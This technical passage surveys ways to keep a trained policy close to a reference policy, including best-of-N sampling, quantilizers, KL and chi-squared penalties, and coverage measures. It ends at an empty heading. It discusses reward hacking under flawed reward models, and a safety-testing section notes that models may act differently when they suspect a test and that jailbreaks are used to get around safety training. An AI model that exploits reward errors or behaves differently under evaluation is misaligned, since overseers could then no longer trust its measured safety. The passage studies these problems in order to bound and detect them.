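When nobody can judge the new responses that a policy moves towards in training, developers can limit how far it moves from a reference policy. Every such limit restricts the density ratio between the two policies in some way, but the limits differ greatly in how much probability they let a single rare response gain.

### Choosing the best of N samples

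Best-of-N sampling needs no further training. The reference policy writes N responses to a prompt, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A response y can come out only if at least one of the N draws produced it. Each draw does so with probability π_ref(y), so

$$\pi_N(y)\;\le\;N\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y).$$

With best-of-N sampling, the density ratio relative to the reference policy never exceeds N, for any reward model. If the reference policy reveals a password in one response per million, best-of-100 sampling reveals it in at most one response per 10,000, even if the reward model gives those responses its highest score.

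The cap also limits the damage from errors in the reward model. Let ε be the model's root mean square error on the reference policy's responses. By the density-ratio inequality, the error on the chosen responses is at most √N times ε. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, combine this with the chance that the N samples include nothing good. For rewards between 0 and 1, regret against a comparison policy π_c is at most of order

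$$\frac{C\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon,\qquad C=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_c}\!\left[\frac{\pi_c(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

This C is the average density ratio under π_c, which never exceeds the largest ratio. With C = 10, ε = 0.01 and fixed multipliers of 1, the bound is 0.56 at N = 100, 0.31 at N = 440 and 1.00 at N = 10,000, where it guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues construct problems where regret does grow roughly as √N · ε, so the rise isn't a weakness of the proof. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, they found that accuracy first rose with N and then fell. If the largest density ratio of π_c is also small, the first term shrinks exponentially and best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal. But a developer rarely knows the right N, which can differ from prompt to prompt.

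### Sampling from the top fraction

A quantilizer applies a cap directly. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it for agents whose utility function leaves out something the designers care about. The designer chooses a fraction q and a base distribution D over actions, such as how often people take each one. The agent ranks the actions by estimated utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q of D.

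Discarding everything else and rescaling divides each remaining probability by q, so no action's probability rises more than 1/q-fold. If h(a) ≥ 0 is the harm from action a, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,h(a).$$

A 0.1-quantilizer does at most ten times the expected harm of the reference policy, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. Best of 10 has the same cap, but if no two scores tie, its choice outscores 91% of the reference policy's responses on average, compared with 95% for a 0.1-quantilizer's choice. Taylor proved that no strategy with the same cap achieves a higher estimated utility than the quantilizer.

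Rewarding an agent for imitation is not enough to cap the density ratio between its policy and the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* points out that an agent maximising utility plus a bonus for likely actions tends to settle on one action. If the base distribution is uniform over a million actions, the ratio for that action is a million.

Both caps are only as good as the base policy. If people cause an accident in 5% of cases, a 0.1-quantilizer may do so in 50%. The harm bound also assumes that whatever the utility function omits can only make an action worse. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when omitted effects can also be good. Suppose each action in the top-scoring tenth has a hidden harm of 5, while half of all actions, none of them in that tenth, have a hidden benefit of 1. The average hidden effect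 is 0, so the base distribution looks harmless, but a 0.1-quantilizer causes a hidden harm of 5 every time. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than full optimisation in all three, but clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping robot task, with q = 0.01. The theory applied only to another of the three, a pinball game, where the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

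Repeated decisions weaken the cap further, because the ratios multiply, as they do in importance sampling. Keeping the total ratio to 10 over twenty decisions requires q = 0.89 at each step, so the agent can discard only the worst 11% of actions each time. The agent can instead quantilize over complete plans, which keeps the 1/q bound but requires a base distribution over plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to Markov decision processes and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

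### What 3.6 nats of KL divergence allow

Preference training usually penalises KL divergence instead of capping the ratio. For best-of-N, the divergence from the reference policy is at most

$$\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N},$$

which is 3.6 nats for N = 100 (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give). To see where this comes from, rank the reference policy's responses by score on a scale u from 0 to 1. The best of N has density Nu^(N−1) on this scale, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound, although earlier papers had treated it as exact. With only two equally likely responses, for example, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69.

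Another policy can spend the same 3.6 nats very differently. Suppose some disastrous response has a probability of 10⁻¹⁷ under the reference policy. The new policy gives it 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its divergence is

$$0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{10^{-17}}+0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{1-10^{-17}}\;\approx\;3.68-0.09\;=\;3.59.$$

The response's density ratio is 10¹⁶, but the penalty depends on the ratio's natural logarithm, which is only about 37. The policy gives this response a tenth of the time, so the response contributes about 3.7 to the average penalty.

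The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]-1.$$

For best of 100 this is at most about 49. For the policy with the disastrous response it is about 0.1 × 10¹⁶, or 10¹⁵. In general, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that no outcome of probability p under the reference policy can have a probability above √(p(1 + χ²)) under the new one. Setting each limit just loose enough to permit best of 100 gives:

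| Limit on the new policy | Highest probability for an outcome that starts at 10⁻¹⁷ |
|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 100 | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 49 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| KL divergence at most 3.6 nats | 10% |
| Total variation distance at most 0.945 | 94.5% |

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, likewise warn that total variation is a much worse choice than KL.

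The same inequality shows that the average reward error under the new policy is at most √(1 + χ²) times ε, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. A policy's estimated reward minus this amount is a lower bound on its true reward, so penalising chi-squared divergence is a form of pessimism.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build this penalty into DPO. Write z for the density ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). DPO treats β ln z as a response's reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Their method, χPO, replaces it with

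$$\beta\,(z+\ln z)$$

and clips the difference between the two responses' implied rewards. The extra z comes from penalising chi-squared divergence as well as KL. The KL part remains because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some probabilities to exactly 0, which breaks the step that removes the reward model.

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response once in a million times, and the learned reward puts it 1 unit above all others, which tie. The best policies under the two penalties then give it with these probabilities:

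| β | KL penalty alone | KL and chi-squared penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.0009% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.0018% |

If rewards lie between 0 and R, adding the chi-squared penalty lowers the upper bound on the optimal policy's density ratio from order e^{R/β} to order 1 + R/β.

With a suitable β, χPO has a single-policy guarantee. For n comparisons, its regret against π_c is at most of order

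$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where C is again the average density ratio of π_c, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and V bounds the differences in implied reward. The candidates must include the best policy under the combined penalty, and preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model. With R = 1, V = 2, C = 10, a logarithm of 20 and a million comparisons, the bound is about 0.21. With R = 5 and V = 10, the factor in front rises from 15 to 220,000 and the guarantee is useless. The best β also depends on C, which nobody knows in advance; a β chosen without it gives a bound proportional to C instead of √C.

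Even so, this is an advance over methods that need coverage of every policy. Huang and colleagues construct a problem where DPO's regret shrinks only as 1/ln n for any β, while χPO's shrinks as 1/√n. They also show that adding a term to DPO for imitating the reference policy's responses doesn't give the same guarantee unless the policy class meets a convexity condition that language models don't satisfy.

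Their experiments trained models to summarise Reddit posts:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is a common setting for DPO, and the difference there is within the margin of error. χPO does better than DPO when the penalty is weak or training goes on too long.

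A chi-squared penalty can also work without training. In their best-of-N analysis, Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm that draws samples from the reference policy and computes a threshold λ from their scores. It then draws fresh samples, rejects those that score below λ, and accepts each of the others with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ. Extra samples make this procedure more accurate without making it choose more extreme responses, because β, not N, controls how selective it is. Its regret is at most of order √C · ε, which no method can improve by more than a constant factor. In the earlier example, √C · ε is 0.03, a tenth of the best-of-N bound at its best N.

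### Reward errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail even when it keeps the divergence close to zero. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a learned score that equals true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that, with a heavy-tailed error, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, but no better true quality than the reference policy.

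For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy, for t above 1. A new policy raises this probability to 10/t for one large t and leaves everything else in proportion:

| t | Chance of an error above t: reference policy | Chance: new policy | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

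In the second row, the score rises just as much with a five-hundredth of the KL divergence, and the gain comes from responses so rare that they barely affect average quality. With a light tail such as e^{−t}, the same change raises the score by about 10 and the KL divergence by about 10 nats at either threshold.

Stronger constraints work with heavier-tailed errors. A chi-squared limit works if the errors have finite variance, because the gain from errors is at most √χ² times their standard deviation. In the table, the chi-squared divergence would be about 100,000 in the first row and 100 million in the second. If the chance of exceeding t were 1/t^1.5, the variance would be infinite and a chi-squared limit would fail too. A cap of N on the density ratio would still work, because it needs only a finite average error.

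Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. This can fail when errors are not independent of quality. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and only responses with quality between −1 and 1 have errors, which have a standard deviation of 2. Selecting for very high scores then mostly picks responses from that range, so average quality never rises much above 1.

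The evidence on actual reward models is fairly reassuring. Scores from two open reward models looked light-tailed on 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, apart from an ambiguous result for one model on random text. A search for responses with extreme scores also found little to exploit. A policy that gave the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02, though a stronger search might find something worse.

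Clipping the score rules out heavy tails, but it can distort a reward whose true values vary widely. A trading system, for instance, would have no incentive to choose a large loss over a huge one if clipping gave both the same score.

### Limiting where a policy goes

Most penalties compare the actions two policies take in the same state, but over many steps, small differences in actions can lead to very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated diabetes treatment whose reward counts the cost of insulin but not the patient's health. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time than the base policy takes similar actions, yet glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

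They instead apply the chi-squared divergence to occupancies. Let r > 0 be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true one over the base policy's state-action pairs. Measure each policy's gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. Then

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1r\Bigl(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Bigr).$$

The proof splits the standardised proxy into r times the standardised true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder with variance 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the rise in the remainder's mean to √χ². With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, a χ² divergence of 2.25 guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.125, while a divergence of 4 allows it to fall by up to 0.25.

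To use the bound, someone must know the correlation r, and the policy must stay within the base policy's support, because otherwise the divergence is infinite. The correlation must also be high for the bound to help much. The proxy gain cannot exceed √χ², and the guaranteed true gain is positive only if the proxy gain is more than √(1 − r²) times that maximum. With r = 0.5, the proxy gain must be more than about 87% of the maximum. By contrast, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can give such a lower bound in general.

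In practice, they train a second network to tell the two policies' state-action pairs apart and estimate the divergence from its output, so the exact guarantee doesn't carry over. They compared penalties in five environments, using the best setting of each. Higher true rewards are better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
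| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Chi-squared on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

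Switching the penalty from actions to occupancy mattered most for glucose, where the action penalties did slightly worse than the base policy. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that answers a single prompt, but they differ once a model holds long conversations or uses tools.

### When the reference policy is only an imitation

All these limits measure distance from the reference policy, which for a language model is a learned imitation of people. Cohen and colleagues show that a policy can be close to an imitator without being close to the people it imitates. Suppose a person never takes some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1% because the data can't quite rule it out. A policy identical to the imitator has a KL divergence of 0 from it and an infinite divergence from the person. Best-of-100 sampling could raise the action's probability to nearly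 10%.

The problem is worst in new situations. The theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives weight to every computable pattern of behaviour, and more to those with shorter programs. One is "act like the demonstrator until some event happens for the first time, then maximise reward". Before the event, the data fit this pattern as well as plain imitation. If the switch adds 50 bits to the program, the imitator gives it at least 2⁻⁵⁰ times the weight of the same pattern without the switch. A trained policy can therefore follow it after the event with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 50 bits, or 35 nats, however long it runs. Over a million tokens, that is 0.000035 nats per token.

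More demonstrations hardly help. They make simple unprecedented events rarer, but the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. In an experiment with Mixtral as the base policy, Cohen and colleagues found that training did exploit the model's tendency to leave some probability on simple behaviour, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but no practical version exists yet.

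### What closeness costs

Beirami and colleagues note that a small KL divergence from the reference policy helps a model keep the abilities it already had, and that best-of-N achieves very good trade-offs between win rate and divergence with N below 1,000. KL penalties have also often been enough in practice. With common settings, DPO roughly matched χPO, and in the language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a KL penalty did almost as well as a chi-squared penalty and far better than no penalty. These are good reasons to keep using a well-tuned KL penalty for short tasks. However, Kwa and colleagues argue that the penalty alone can't explain why preference training works as well as it does.

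How much improvement is lost by staying close to the reference policy depends on how good that policy is. In the glucose task, training with the occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11%, presumably because good policies there are quite different from the reference policy.

Any limit on density ratios applies equally to excellent new responses and disastrous ones. If the reference policy finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, best of 100 returns it at most 0.01% of the time. Even with a perfect checker for that proof, returning it more than half the time takes about 700,000 samples. With an imperfect reward model, drawing that many samples can make a harmful response up to 700,000 times as likely. Developers can safely relax the limit only if they have evidence about the responses it was restricting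 (see "Measuring coverage and collecting what is missing").

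## Measuring coverage and collecting what is missing

Developers can measure some aspects of coverage before relying on a guarantee, although they can rarely compute the coefficient in the theorem. If the measurements show a gap, collecting new data may close it.

### Why the true coefficient is usually out of reach

A developer needs the policy's occupancy to compute a density ratio, and that occupancy depends on where every action leads, including actions with no data. Steier notes that computing the coefficient of an optimal policy also requires knowing that policy, which is what learning was meant to find. The data distribution is often unknown too, and a sample cannot show how rare a case is if the case does not appear in it.

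Steier suggests estimating the ratios for one candidate policy. The developer fits a model of the environment, simulates the policy in it, and trains a classifier to tell the simulated state-action pairs from the logged ones. With equal numbers of both, a pair that the classifier attributes to the policy with 90% probability has an estimated ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9. But the simulation is least reliable where data are missing, which is where the ratios are largest. Steier also recommends clipping extreme ratios to stabilise the estimates, but a worst-case theorem depends on the largest ratio, which clipping removes. With many recorded features, the classifier may separate almost all the pairs, for the same reason that overlap fails with many covariates.

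### Effective sample size

The effective sample size combines the ratios w₁, …, wₙ of the n logged examples into one number:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals n, the number of examples, if all the density ratios are the same, and 1 if a single example has all the weight. When the data cover the policy and the sample is large, it is roughly n divided by the average density ratio under the policy.

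Suppose a log contains 9,990 examples of action A and ten of B, and a policy picks each action half the time. The ratios are about 0.5 for A and 500 for B, so the effective sample size is 10,000²/(9,990 × 0.25 + 10 × 250,000), or about 40. This means the log is about as useful for evaluating the policy as 40 examples drawn from the policy itself. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) describes a stricter version, which is 1 divided by the largest share of the total weight on any single example. Each example of B has 5% of the weight, so the stricter figure is 20.

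Steier's rule of thumb is an effective sample size of at least 200 and a 99th-percentile ratio of at most 30. The log fails the first check but passes the second, because B makes up less than 1% of the examples.

Effective sample size can be misleading when the policy visits cases missing from the log. If the policy picks A half the time and otherwise picks C, an action that is not in the log, all the A examples have equal weight and the effective sample size is 9,990, which looks almost perfect even though half of the policy's decisions have no data. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) shows the same failure in neural networks that learn to draw samples from a target distribution. Networks that covered two of the target's eight clusters had effective sample sizes of 91–97% of the maximum while missing 78–87% of the target's probability. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) likewise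 treats a low effective sample size as a sign of trouble but does not treat a high one as proof of good performance.

If the developer knows the ratios exactly, their plain average is a partial check, since it should be close to 1 if the data cover everything the policy does. In the example with C, the average is 0.5 because half of the policy's probability lies outside the log. The effective sample size does not reflect this gap, because multiplying all the ratios by the same number leaves it unchanged.

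### The spectrum of the feature covariance

When a model is linear in known features, the data have to cover directions in feature space. The matrix Σ, the average of φφᵀ over the data, where φ is the feature vector, shows how well they do. If the features average zero, Σ is their covariance matrix. Each eigenvector of Σ is a direction, and its eigenvalue is the average squared length of the feature vectors along that direction. A very small eigenvalue in the spectrum (the list of eigenvalues) means that the data barely contain the corresponding combination of features.

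For example, give each road a first feature of +1 if it is a motorway and −1 if it is a lane, and a second feature of +1 if it has a toll and −1 if it is free. In the log, 99% of the roads are toll motorways or free lanes, in equal numbers, and the other 1% are divided equally between free motorways and toll lanes. Each feature takes both values half the time, so neither looks poorly covered. But

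$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.98\\0.98&1\end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues of 1.98 and 0.02. For a policy that always takes free motorways, φ = (1, −1) and φᵀΣ⁻¹φ = 2/0.02 = 100, so the model's mean squared error there can be 100 times its error on the log. For toll motorways the same calculation gives 1.01. The eigenvalues themselves change with the units of the features, while φᵀΣ⁻¹φ does not.

Steier's version of this check uses leverage scores, φᵀ(nΣ + λI)⁻¹φ, where λ is a small constant. A score near 1 means that the estimate in that direction depends almost entirely on one example. Steier scores the logged examples, but if the log contained no free motorways or toll lanes, none of its examples would have a high score. It is safer to score the cases that the policy visits.

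No calculation of this kind can detect a missing feature. If free motorways are slow because of their surface, and the features don't record the surface, Σ looks the same whether or not the log contains any bad roads.

### Errors on the trained policy's own samples

The most direct check is to run the trained policy, have people judge a random sample of its choices, and compare their judgements with the model's predictions. This needs no density ratio, because the sample comes from the trained policy's own distribution. In the example where the policy always chose B, a single accurate judgement would have exposed the error. With 1,000 judgements, the basic guarantee of supervised learning gives the model's error rate on that distribution to within 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence.

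This check provides no evidence about options the policy avoids. If the reward model badly underrates an excellent action, the policy never takes it, so the sample never includes it. The result also stops applying once further training changes the policy, which is why on-policy DPO collects new judgements in every round. Finally, the policy has to run before anyone can judge it, and the guarantee may have been meant to justify running it.

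Steier proposes a related test for value functions. On held-out data, it measures the squared difference between f(s, a) and the observed reward plus the best value at the next state. When transitions are random, this test can reject a perfect function, as in the earlier example of a road leading to one of two junctions. Steier also collects the test data with a random or varied policy, so applying a good result to the trained policy still requires a density ratio.

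### The coverage profile of a language model

A developer can compute the probability that a language model gives to any particular response. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Coverage Principle*, use these probabilities to measure whether a model can find good responses by repeated sampling. Let π be the source of the responses that matter, such as people who write correct solutions, and let q be the model. The coverage profile is

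$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,q)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

the share of π's responses whose density ratio is at least N. A coverage coefficient reports only the largest ratio, whereas the profile shows how much of π lies above each threshold. Suppose there is one prompt and π gives three responses:

| Response | Probability under π | Probability under q | Density ratio |
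|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| 2 | 30% | 1% | 30 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.001% | 10,000 |

The profile is 40% at N = 10 and 10% at N = 100. The KL divergence, here the average of ln(π/q) over π's responses, is 2.4. If q's probability for response 3 fell to 10⁻⁵⁰, the divergence would rise to 12.7, while the profile at 100 would stay at 10%. A hundred samples from q would almost certainly miss response 3 either way, so the profile better describes what sampling covers in practice.

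Chen and colleagues prove that the profile bounds, from above and below, how far best-of-N sampling falls short of π when the true reward picks the winner. If Cov_M is at most 1/2 and N is at least 2M ln(1/ε), the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most Cov_M + ε below π's. Here Cov_100 is 0.10, so with ε = 0.01, 921 samples from q give an average reward at most 0.11 below π's. For any π and q, there is also some task on which best-of-N falls short by at least half of Cov_{2N}. For N = 50, that shortfall is at least 0.05 here. The KL divergence alone implies only that Cov_100 is at most 0.65.

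Their main experiment trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. Each graph had four valid paths, but only one counted as correct. One rule determined the correct path in 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule did so in the other 10%, and the model could not learn to tell the two kinds apart. Two idealised models show what can happen:

| Probability of the common rule's path | Probability of the other rule's path | KL divergence | Cov₄ | Success with 8 samples |
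|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 99.6% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.33 | 10% | 95.7% |

The second model has the better KL divergence but is worse at finding the correct path in eight attempts. In the experiment, KL divergence improved throughout training, while the coverage profile first improved and then got worse. For small N, both measures predicted success about equally well across saved versions of the model, and for larger N the profile was the better predictor. In a second experiment, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, but the profile didn't.

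This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from small models on an artificial task designed to produce the conflict. The profile was also easy to compute because the rule gave the correct path a probability of 1, so the density ratio was one divided by the model's probability of that path. For text written by people, nobody knows π(y|x), and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that neither the profile nor KL divergence can then be estimated in general. Both can be estimated when a model is trained to copy another model whose probabilities are available.

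To choose among several saved versions of a model, they propose a tournament that does not need π. The developer compares each version with every other version and counts the examples in the data to which the other version gives at least N times as much probability. The version whose highest count is lowest wins. In the graph task, this picked better versions than choosing the lowest KL divergence. However, if every version gives almost no probability to the same good response, the tournament doesn't reveal the gap because no version has an advantage on that response.

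The profile can also help with a safety check. Let π be the trained policy and q the reference policy that wrote the responses people judged, so that both probabilities are known. If 30 of 1,000 responses sampled from π have a ratio π/q above a million, about 3% of the trained policy's responses are ones the annotators were very unlikely to have seen. A response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so a long but ordinary response can also have a huge ratio. A high share is therefore a reason to inspect those responses, but it doesn't prove that their scores are wrong.

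### What a clean safety test proves

Suppose a model passes all 10,000 of a set of independent safety tests. If its failure rate were p, the chance of passing them all would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls below 5% once p exceeds 0.03%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.03%, but only for prompts drawn from the same distribution as the tests.

The density-ratio inequality extends the result to deployment. If no prompt is more than C times as common in deployment as in testing, the deployment failure rate is at most C times as high:

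| Largest density ratio | Bound on the deployment failure rate | Clean tests needed for a bound of 0.03% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 100,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 1 million |
| Infinite | None | No number is enough |

The tests also have to be independent. If they consist of 100 prompts with 100 paraphrases each, and the model treats all paraphrases of a prompt alike, they count as only 100 tests, and the bound is about 3% even without any shift.

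A developer can choose the test distribution to reduce the damage from later shifts. Suppose 1% of deployment prompts are jailbreaks, which people write to get around a model's safety training. If 10,000 tests follow the same proportions, only about 100 are jailbreaks, so finding no failures would bound the failure rate on jailbreaks at about 3%. If half of the tests are jailbreaks, the bound is 0.06% for jailbreaks and for ordinary prompts separately. The overall bound doubles from 0.03% to 0.06%, but it holds even if jailbreaks become half of all prompts, as long as the mix of prompts within each group stays the same.

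Language models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. If this suspicion changes their behaviour, the situations that matter are those in which a model does not suspect a test. These may be rare in tests but common in deployment, so their density ratio may be very high.

### Forecasting failures that no test showed

A test that records only whether a failure occurred leaves out how likely each query was to cause one. Jones and colleagues (2025) measured each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's response to it shows a given bad behaviour. They found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so developers can use a small test to forecast the highest one in a larger deployment.

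Their method computes a score of −ln(−ln p) for each query with elicitation probability p. It fits a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, then extends the line to rarer queries. This means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor. In the following example, that factor is 2/3:

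| Query | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Worst in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| Worst in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| Worst in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| Worst in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

Sampling one response to each of 1,000 such queries would almost certainly show no failures, even though the forecast is that some query will produce the behaviour once in 60 attempts.

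Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across their experiments on the worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed normally distributed scores. Their method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown, although answers to these questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended tasks.

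The method accounts for deployment involving more queries than testing, but it assumes that both sets of queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may instead adapt their queries to the model. The line also depends on only ten queries, so it can miss a rare group that behaves differently from the rest. Searching deliberately for failures is another option, but Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others that do occur.

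### Exploring to learn an expert's reward

In the farm-track example, we couldn't tell from the logs why the driver avoided the track, because nobody knew where it led. An active learner could drive down it to find out. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) proposes an algorithm, AceIRL, that decides where to explore. On each trip, it records where actions lead and what the expert recommends in the states it visits.

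For each state-action pair, the algorithm computes a margin of error for the inferred reward, which shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of visits. The simpler version treats this margin as the reward and plans the route from the start with the largest total margin. It stops when that total is small enough. The full version predicts how much each exploration plan would reduce the margins. It also considers only policies that could still be optimal, so it doesn't waste visits on state-action pairs that none of those policies would use.

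For S states, A actions, H steps and rewards of up to R_max, both versions need at most about H⁵R_max²SA/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches their bound for a learner with a simulator that can start from any state. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, R_max = 1 and ε = 1, the formula gives 40 million samples.

The experiments used far fewer samples, though the environments were small and the target was only a regret below 40% of the possible range:

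| Method | Samples needed, Four Paths | Samples needed, Double Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | 17,840 | 23,640 |
| AceIRL, simpler version | 24,180 | 16,240 |
| AceIRL, full version | 10,780 | 11,580 |
| Uniform sampling with a simulator | 1,900 | 1,980 |

In the Four Paths environment, the learner has to travel along one of four chains of states to learn what is there. Seeking out uncertainty did worse than random exploration, and the full version of the method did best among those without a simulator. Lindner and colleagues found much smaller differences in three easier environments, and in two of them random exploration did about as well. The theory covers only finite numbers of states and actions. The expert also has to be available to give advice wherever the learner goes, including places the expert would never choose to visit.

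### The best coverage any data could give

Before collecting data, it helps to know how good the coverage could possibly be. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define the coverability coefficient as the lowest worst-case density ratio that any data distribution could achieve:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\min_{\mu}\,\max_{\pi}\,\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}=\sum_{s,a}\max_{\pi}d^{\pi}(s,a).$$

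Both expressions refer to a single time step, and the coefficient for the whole task is the largest over all steps. The second expression adds up the highest probability with which any policy can visit each pair. If no ratio exceeds C, then max_π d^π(s, a) is at most Cμ(s, a) for every pair, so the sum over pairs is at most C. Choosing μ in proportion to the highest visit probabilities achieves equality, so the two expressions are equal.

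Suppose policies can visit three pairs with probabilities of at most 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The coefficient is the sum of these, 1.6, and the pairs make up 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25% of the best dataset. A hard-to-reach pair therefore needs only a small share of the data. For the earlier tree with 59,049 routes, the coefficient is 59,049.

Irrelevant detail doesn't make coverage harder. The grid robot described earlier had a coefficient of at most 400, no matter how many camera images were possible. Xie and colleagues prove that this limit still holds if the images also show something the robot cannot influence, such as passing clouds, even when the clouds at one step depend on those at the step before.

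They also prove that a learner can explore efficiently without knowing the best data distribution. The algorithm, GOLF, keeps every value function that fits the data so far, follows the one that predicts the highest return, and adds the resulting trip to the data. This is the reverse of pessimism. If the high prediction is wrong, the trip usually provides evidence against it, and coverability limits how often the learner can find itself somewhere its data do not cover. With a Bellman-complete class 𝓕 and a total reward of at most 1 per episode, the total regret over T episodes is at most of order

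$$H\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,T\,\ln(TH|\mathcal F|/\delta)\,\ln T}.$$

If H = 10, C_cov = 400 and the first logarithm is 40, reducing the average regret to 0.1 takes about 160 million episodes, even if we ignore the ln T factor and the constant multiplier.

Weaker kinds of coverage are enough for learning from fixed data, but they do not make exploration easy. In every environment, the optimal policy's own occupancy covers that policy perfectly. This is true even in the tree, where finding the best route still takes a huge number of attempts. Xie and colleagues prove a similar negative result for coverage of Bellman errors, the kind that allowed a small coefficient for roads with familiar features. Even if some distribution covers those errors well, the number of trajectories needed can grow exponentially with the coefficient and the number of steps, up to the number of states.

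### When exploration is unsafe or impossible

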